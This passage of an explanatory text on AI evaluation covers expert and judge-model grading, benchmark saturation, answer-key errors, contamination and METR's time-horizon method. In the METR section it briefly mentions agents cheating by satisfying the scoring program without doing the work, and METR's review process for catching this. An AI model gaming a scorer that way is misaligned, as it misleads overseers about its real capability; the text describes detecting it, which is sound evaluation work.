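Another way to improve the votes is to select people with relevant expertise to cast them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, asked professionals to compare a model's work with that of a human expert in the same occupation. The study used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing plan or a sales forecast, and produced a finished version of each. A task took an expert about seven hours on average.

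For a subset of 220 tasks, the researchers gave other professionals the request, the reference files and the unlabelled results, and asked them to rank the results. They ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. A comparison took well over an hour. The graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's work 47.6% of the time.

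The grading was only partly blind because a model's style could reveal its identity. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Averaging over thousands of comparisons reduces the effect of individual disagreements, but not the effect of a preference that most graders share. Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Part of Claude's lead may therefore reflect how its documents looked, although appearance is also part of quality for a client who has to present the slides.

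Some of GPT-5's failures were easy to prevent. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers added a prompt telling it to inspect its files. That prompt and some changes to the harness raised its win rate by five percentage points, so the original score had understated what the model could do. But the tasks came with unusually full instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what the client wanted. The tasks also left out confidential data, specialist software and conversations with colleagues.

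A win rate can therefore give a poor idea of how much work a model would save. The researchers estimated the time an expert would need if she asked a model for a draft, checked it, and did the job herself whenever the draft was not good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the time for checking, $w$ the model's win rate and $H$ the expert's time without help. For GPT-5, the averages were about 4.5 minutes for $M$, 109 for $R$ and 404 for $H$, with a win rate of 39%, which gives a total of about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. The estimate doesn't account for the harm from errors that nobody catches. Other professionals re-examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost and called about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it contained a wrong diagnosis.

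Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI had reported 70.9% for one version of GPT-5.2 by the time Arora (2025) examined the benchmark in *GDPVAL* in December 2025. It later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so two equally good professionals would each score above 50% against the other. The test consists of separate, well-described pieces of work, so GPT-5.5's score does not mean that it could do 85% of anybody's job. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship, include no GDPval score.

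### How a judge model works

Professionals take well over an hour per comparison, so few testers can afford to hire them for every new model. Most use a judge model instead. To compare two summaries of the pool report, the tester writes a prompt containing the report, both summaries labeled A and B, and criteria such as "is the recommendation correct?" and "could a busy councillor follow it?". The tester also asks for reasons, followed by a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read. The tester then repeats the comparison with the summaries in the opposite order and counts a win only if the same summary comes out ahead both times. After many comparisons, the tester computes a win rate from the verdicts or puts them into a rating formula like Arena's. Before relying on the result, a careful tester has people judge a sample of the comparisons and checks how often they agree with the judge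 model.

Judge models can also score one output at a time against a rubric, a list of requirements that are each marked as met or not met. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health, so the judge model only has to check whether an answer meets a physician's requirements.

The use of models as raters spread after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, a group that included the founders of Chatbot Arena, published MT-Bench. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of expert raters, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to about 66% and 63%.

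The same study documented the main biases. When the researchers showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded answers with reworded repetitions of the same points. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 and Claude seemed to favour their own answers more than human raters did, though there were too few data to be sure. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 got 14 of 20 gradings wrong, sometimes because it copied mistakes from the answer it was grading. When it had a reference solution, it got only three wrong.

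### Correcting the biases

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias but doubles the computation. To correct for length, Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to a judge's verdicts and estimated what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. Before the correction, telling one model to be brief or wordy could move its win rate from 23% to 64%. After it, the range was 42% to 52%.

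To keep judges from favouring their own developer's models, testers can combine judges from several companies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that the company uses for its test of long office projects. One judge, drawn from the panel, decides each comparison. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models for businesses, also allows for erratic verdicts in that test. If the better text would win with probability $P$ before a perfect judge, and a real judge reports the right winner with probability $\eta$, the better text wins with probability

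$$\eta P + (1-\eta)(1-P)$$

With $P$ at 80% and $\eta$ at 90%, that comes to 74%. An erratic judge makes models look more alike than they are. The formula corrects for this, but it cannot correct for a preference that all three judges share.

Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of GDPval, in which models work on the 220 public tasks and a panel of judge models, rather than professionals, evaluates the results. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The error margins were about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. Unlike the original scores, these ratings do not compare models with professionals,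 so they are not comparable with the 84.9%.

Such ratings can disagree with other measures of the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of several benchmarks, but about 45 points less on the company's own version of GDPval. A 45-point deficit means losing 56% of comparisons. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45, and may have spent less effort on finishing its documents. On the office projects, the judges rated Astra's analysis higher than Sol's but its presentation lower. A tester who asked the judges only which document was better would have had to guess the reasons for their choice.

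### When the judge is no better than the judged

Testers of frontier models often have no judge that is better at the task than the model being tested. A judge that would have made the same mistake as the model is likely to approve it, and an average over thousands of such verdicts will look precise but still be wrong.

Michael Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect and compared the marks with those of judge models. The judges often looked reliable overall but did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves. A small judge given correct reference answers written by people agreed with the human marks more often than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did with references written by a model. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the professionals'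 agreement with each other. But Patwardhan and colleagues found lower agreement on the work of OpenAI's own strongest models, and they recommend the grader only as a substitute when experts are too expensive.

Agreement between judge models does not show that their ratings are correct. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from old benchmarks on which the best models have nearly equal scores. Their method enters eight models' answers in a knockout tournament. One model judges each match, and another writes a more detailed checklist for the next round. For one programming problem, a vague checklist item about unstated details became a question about whether the program rejects 3.0 when the task calls for an integer. The tournament needs about 12 model calls per task, compared with 28 for comparing every pair, and on one benchmark it cost $59 instead of $174.

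The method's rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with the ranking from all the pairs, and the same model came first in four repeated runs. But a judge model had also decided the pairs in the full ranking. The method therefore reliably reproduces a judge model's full ranking with fewer comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the judge is right. On GSM8K, whose problems have definite answers, the judge's ranking correlated negatively (−0.57) with the ranking by correct answers. This may be chance, since the eight models had nearly equal scores. A human check of the disputed answers would have helped to settle the question.

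People can repair part of the problem by checking a random sample. Suppose a judge model approves 80% of 2,000 summaries. On 200 of them, which people also read, the judge approves 79% and the people 68%. The tester subtracts the difference, 11 points, and reports 69% for the whole set:

$$\text{corrected score} = \bar J_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar H - \bar J\right)_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $\bar J$ is the judge's approval rate and $\bar H$ is the people's. The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it, but the result is still uncertain because the human sample is small. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2025) showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

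The sample must also come from the model under test. A correction that fits last year's model, which made obvious errors, may be wrong for a new one whose errors are harder to see. People can also correct a judge only where their own verdicts are more trustworthy than the judge's. The pool report needs a rater who reads all of it, and a long legal analysis needs a lawyer who can spend an afternoon on it, though a second lawyer may still disagree.

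### Creative writing

Readers may disagree about a story or poem without any of them being wrong, and testers have tried to make such judgments more definite. In a study first released in 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted a classic psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, and ten experienced writers applied them to 48 stories. The stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many of the questions as the stories by the models of the time. The researchers also had language models answer the questions, and none of the models' answers correlated positively with the writers'. Several current rankings of creative writing still rely on language models as judges.

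Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that no model can reach a perfect score on such tasks. He defines a task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can remove, and divides the remainder in two:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The gap $\delta_r$ comes from facts that somebody could have put in the prompt, such as who will read the poem. The gap $\delta_u$ comes from matters of taste with no settled answer. If 60% of readers like rhyme and 40% dislike it, no single poem will suit them all, though a model given a reader's preference can write to suit that reader. As evidence, Majumdar notes that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, whereas top scores on mathematics benchmarks, where they have levelled off, did so near 100%.

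The mathematical ceiling limits how well a model can predict one particular target text, but many different stories can be good, so it limits creative writing less than it might seem to. Majumdar makes this allowance for computer programs by treating all programs that pass the tests as equivalent, but readers have no comparable test for stories. The levelling off could also come from a judge or rubric that rarely gives full marks.

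Results can depend on who the readers are and how the model was prepared. In 2025 Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and ordinary readers to compare passages that human experts and AI had written in the style of well-known authors, without telling them which were which. When the models were only prompted, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, after which the trained writers preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality. The first result was accurate for prompted models, but it poorly predicted what the same technology could do after more training.

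## How long benchmarks stay useful, and how often they are wrong

An answer key settles most disputes about taste. Luck still affects the score, because the questions in a benchmark are only a sample of those the tester could have asked. Suppose one model gets 93% of 400 questions right and another gets 90%. The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would move if the tester drew 400 other questions of the same kind. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions, it is

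$$\text{SE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

That comes to 1.3 points for the first model and 1.5 for the second. The standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{1.3^2+1.5^2}$, or about 2 points. Researchers usually want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors before they treat it as real. This difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so the test has not established which model is better. To reach 1.96 with the same two scores, it would have needed about 660 questions.

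A tester who has each model's individual answers can compare the models more precisely without writing new questions, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose the first model alone solves 20 questions, the second alone solves 8, and on the other 372 they are both right or both wrong. The standard error of the difference is then only 1.3 points, so the 3-point gap becomes convincing. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended such paired comparisons in 2024, but nobody can make them from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

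On a small benchmark, even a record score can be due to chance. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on 48 research-level mathematics problems. It solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead of about two percentage points, which Epoch AI noted was not statistically significant.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

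A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. To find out how common this is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They took most of them from the reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark they compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

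$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When the gap is small compared with the error, $R$ is near zero and the index $S$ is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating, the researchers treated a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the first and fifth scores on a 400-question test are 93% and 90%, the test counts as having 20 questions. The standard error rises from 2 points to 8.8, $R$ is 0.34, and the index is 0.89, which is high. With all 400 questions,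 $R$ is 1.52 and the index is about 0.10, which is low.

The table below does the same for five benchmarks the paper describes in detail. The last column is recalculated from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
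| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The paper's sensitivity analysis shows that switching from $\sqrt{n}$ to $n$ changes the benchmarks' levels much more than their order. Across the whole set, the rank correlation is 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five categories. The study is therefore good evidence that some benchmarks are much more compressed at the top than others. It is much weaker evidence that nearly half are saturated, since another defensible choice would have given a different fraction.

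Neither the full number of questions nor its square root is clearly the right choice. The full number is correct if the only uncertainty comes from which questions the tester drew. But scores also vary with the format of the prompt and the harness, and adding questions does not remove that variation. Some allowance for it is reasonable, though nothing in particular suggests using the square root.

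The formula also ignores how close the scores are to the maximum. The best models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which left little to measure. On LiveBench the best models were bunched around 79%, yet LiveBench got an even higher index. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for scores that bunch far below the maximum. The scores of a better generation of models may well spread out again on such a test.

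### What makes a benchmark last

Akhtar and colleagues tested six ideas about why benchmarks saturate. They expected public tests to saturate faster than those with hidden questions, English-only tests faster than multilingual ones, and closed-ended tests faster than open-ended ones. They also expected faster saturation in older and more popular tests and in tests that fill in a template. Finally, they expected questions written by people to last longer than synthetic ones.

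As expected, older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often: 54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The selection of benchmarks may have hidden part of the effect, because an old benchmark qualified only if its leaderboard was up to date, and people have little reason to maintain a leaderboard for a test that every model passes.

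The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower $S$ for the same gap. Larger tests separate close models better, but the regression is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers warn that age may still explain some of the difference. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one example of a durable test, but models have since reached about 98% on the original version, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

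The study found no sign that hiding the questions helped, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. It also found no meaningful difference between closed-ended and open-ended tests, or between templated and other tests. Multilingual tests were 16 months younger on average, which may explain why they looked more durable.

A benchmark's age may matter because developers keep adjusting their models to score well on it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) connect this with Goodhart's law, an idea from economic policy that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They add that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid. If the benchmark covered the skill properly, the models may have learned it.

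### From GLUE to FrontierMath

Researchers were replacing benchmarks that had become too easy even before chatbots were popular. In April 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. By mid-2019 models had passed its human baseline of 87.1. Wang and colleagues had already published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, that May. Models from Microsoft and Google passed its human baseline of 89.8 about twenty months later.

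Those results did not mean that models understood language as well as people. As described earlier, BERT had succeeded on one of GLUE's tasks by using crude rules to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The human baselines were also average scores for paid annotators with brief training rather than careful experts.

FrontierMath's hardest tier stayed useful for about 14 months, even though its problems can take a specialist weeks. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen*, by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

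The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so Astra's score means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. The corrections cannot explain a large part of the rise, because 31 of the original problems needed no correction and the first models failed nearly all of those too.

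Other demanding tests are also nearing saturation. METR's suite of long tasks is close to its ceiling, and OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, though that result depends on the harness.

### Errors in the answer key

The June update also covered the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Of 350 problems in all, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, so 42% were faulty. Mathematicians had written and vetted every problem. Human reviewers had earlier estimated the error rate at about one in twenty, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog.

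An AI-assisted review found most of the errors those reviewers had missed. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people then checked the whole set. A model's disagreements with the answer key are of little use for finding errors in the key until the model is usually right, so the errors in a hard benchmark may be found only when models have nearly mastered it.

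Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how such errors can lower scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it but received no credit. In another case, a public problem was misstated, and the answer key rejected several models' correct answers to the question as written.

Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to have reached a limit. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of several models and found that they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other run had solved, so the models seemed to be near their limit. Some of the unsolved problems were presumably among those that Epoch AI later corrected, and more attempts at those would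 not have helped.

SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, has had similar trouble. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released it in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the project's code as it was before the programmers dealt with the report. The model has to change the code to resolve the report. The tester then runs tests that failed before the programmers' own fix and passed after it, along with others that should keep passing. The best model at launch, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

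The tests in SWE-bench were each written to check one particular fix, so some of them require details that the task description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, about twice its 16% on the original SWE-bench.

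The selected tasks had problems too. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500, choosing those that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the scores no longer measured coding ability well and stopped reporting them. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case as a plateau caused by a faulty test rather than by a limit of the models.

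One of these faults lowers scores and the other raises them. A test that requires an unstated detail penalises a model that solves the problem in a different way, but a model that has memorised the programmers' fix can supply the detail. A pass on such a task may be better evidence of memorisation than of skill. The audit did not cover the tasks that models usually passed, so it does not show how many of those had tests that were too lenient.

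OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set that Scale AI published in 2025. Some of its tasks come from private commercial code, which makes leaks less likely but also prevents outsiders from checking those tasks for the kind of fault OpenAI found in the Verified set.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmarks. Researchers can also leak a test by entering its questions into a service whose data the developer can use for training. In 2024 Simone Balloccu and colleagues estimated that published studies had exposed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in this way.

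A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually have no access to the data. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on at least one of those files.

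Other methods need only the model. In 2024 Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact missing words 57% of the time, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the subject, since a question can have countless wrong answers. Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) used the order of the questions in a benchmark file. A model that has not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a random shuffle. A clearly higher probability suggests that the model trained on the file, though the method requires access to the model's probabilities.

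These methods don't show how much the leak raised the score. To measure that, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the new set to the old one on measures such as the number of steps and the human success rate. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The strongest models of the time had little or no drop.

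Bean and colleagues cite lower scores on new questions as a likely sign that contamination helped raise GSM8K scores over the years. The experiment supports this for the weaker models. It also shows that a model can have seen a test's questions and still be able to solve new ones. Leaked questions may add a few points to a score that would have been high anyway.

Larger drops are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The Italian company noze, in *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* (2026), points out that the model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have learned the historical cases from published accounts, but the new cases may also be harder. Without the kind of matching that Zhang and colleagues did, the 61-point drop is an upper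 limit on the effect of memory.

OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to many of its problems. Epoch AI withholds some problems or solutions from OpenAI to check whether this access helps its models. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were withheld. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it lacked. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The results do not suggest that access gave the model a consistent advantage, but with so few withheld problems and solutions, a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

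### Hidden, renewed and generated questions

Testers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check them. FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for so long partly because few people could see its questions. Secrecy also weakens with use, because to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

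Renewing the questions avoids much of this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent material, which a model cannot have seen if its training ended earlier. But people have to keep writing and checking new questions, and a score from March may not be comparable with one from September if the new questions are harder. The index for LiveBench also suggests that renewal does not prevent saturation.

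A program can also generate questions, for example by putting new names and numbers into an arithmetic problem. This costs almost nothing per question and stops models from simply memorising the answers. But the program must also be able to calculate the answers, and a model may instead learn the pattern behind the questions, since a thousand problems about trains that leave two stations at different times are in some ways the same problem.

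A newer remedy is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark built from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. No answer can leak before someone finds it, and the benchmark has no answer key that could contain mistakes, though someone could still translate a conjecture into Lean incorrectly.

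Each of the five AIs in the first round had a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 for the whole set. Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the others solved none. It is hard to rank the other four from these scores. The benchmark will also become less useful over time, because a published proof of any of the 68 conjectures can end up in the training data of later models.

### Whether the questions measure the right thing

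A benchmark can be new, large and free of errors and still measure the capability in its title poorly. The review by Bean and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the broadest check of this so far. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, used GPT-4o mini to help screen them, and had 29 experts read those that introduced a suitable benchmark.

Benchmark makers often used whatever questions were available. They reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and used a language model to write some of the questions in 31.2%. Only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues explain why this matters with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.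 Yet people might easily read the score as a measure of general mathematical reasoning.

Of the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third compared the benchmark with others for the same ability, and about a third compared it with human performance. These percentages are approximate, because agreement was moderate (a kappa-type measure of 0.52) when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

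The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues apply to GSM8K. They judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, with new questions and a large enough sample, and their main doubts are about what people conclude from it. A word problem requires reading, reasoning and arithmetic, so a wrong answer does not show which of these failed. They suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, and letting the model submit an expression such as 17 × 24 instead of the product, so that multiplication errors would not count as reasoning failures. They also recommend sorting errors by type. If a model fails mostly because it misreads long sentences, developers should not treat its score as a measure of mathematical ability.

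### Linking old tests and new ones

Because benchmarks wear out, no single one covers more than a few years of progress. GPT-4 would score about zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra would get nearly everything right on GSM8K, so neither test can show how far apart the two are. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks to put such models on one scale. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025. It uses the same kind of curve as the educational tests mentioned at the start:

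$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b=\sigma\big(a_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Models tested on both old and new benchmarks provide the link. Suppose that $a_b=1$ for two tests, an old one and a new one. On the old test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%. On the new test, B scores 12% and a later model, C, scores 50%. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the old test puts B 2 units above A, and the new one puts C 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, though they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score about 98% on the old test, which could be checked by running C on it.

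The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale is not necessarily as useful, or as hard to achieve, as the same gain lower down.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which requires scores on tests of very different abilities to rise together. This is a strong form of the convergence that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* looks for. Scores often do rise together, but Epoch AI's separate indices show where the assumption starts to fail. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but in software engineering it has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167, so someone choosing a model to write software would do better to ignore the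 general ranking.

Another assumption is that a benchmark's difficulty stays fixed. If B had seen some of the old test's questions and its true score was 80% instead of 88%, it would be 1.4 units above A, and C would be 3.4 units above A instead of 4. An error in one linking model's score shifts every model placed on the scale through it. In practice, many models link the tests, and their errors partly cancel. But if contamination raises scores on old tests generally, adding more models won't remove the distortion. Correcting the answer key also changes a test's difficulty, so the two versions of FrontierMath have to count as separate tests.

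The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing gives a multiple-choice test a floor near 25%, and an answer key that is wrong for one question in twenty gives a model that is always right a ceiling near 95%. Small faults have large effects near either end of the curve. In the example, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70. Epoch AI therefore needs benchmarks on which the newest models score in the middle, and these are the hardest to keep in supply. Even from a well-supported score of 166, a manager cannot tell whether the model can finish a job that takes a person an afternoon.

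## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. It gives a model tasks that range from one second's work to more than a day's work, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of results, calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. More generally, a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a stated probability. An agent is a model in a harness that takes many steps towards a goal.

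A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR wants tasks that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

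### How METR runs a test

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1\times4}$, or two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

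When a new model comes out, the researchers choose a harness for it by trying the model on a small development set of tasks, with general-purpose harnesses or with coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. They also fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The development tasks are separate from the main set, so the researchers cannot adjust the harness to the tasks used to measure the model.

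They then start six independent runs on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. The thousand or so runs should take only a day, but in practice the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and the researchers have to restart. Afterwards they check that the model had enough tokens and look for cheating, which here means satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores.

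All this takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR does not have the staff to cover every release. When it updated its results in May 2026, it had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

### From success rates to a horizon

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. For a task that takes people a time $t$, the predicted probability of success is

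$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ is the steepness of the curve. If $t=h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Because of the logarithms, increasing $t$ from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as increasing it from eight hours to sixteen. A program searches for the $h$ and $b$ that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR weights each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks by $1/\sqrt{n}$.

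Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.5.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% |

The model's 80% horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 0.8. At that length, $e^{-0.5x}$ is 1/4, where $x$ is the number of times four hours is halved. So $x$ is $2\ln 4$, or 2.77, and four hours halved 2.77 times is about 35 minutes. With a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon would be 92 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability.

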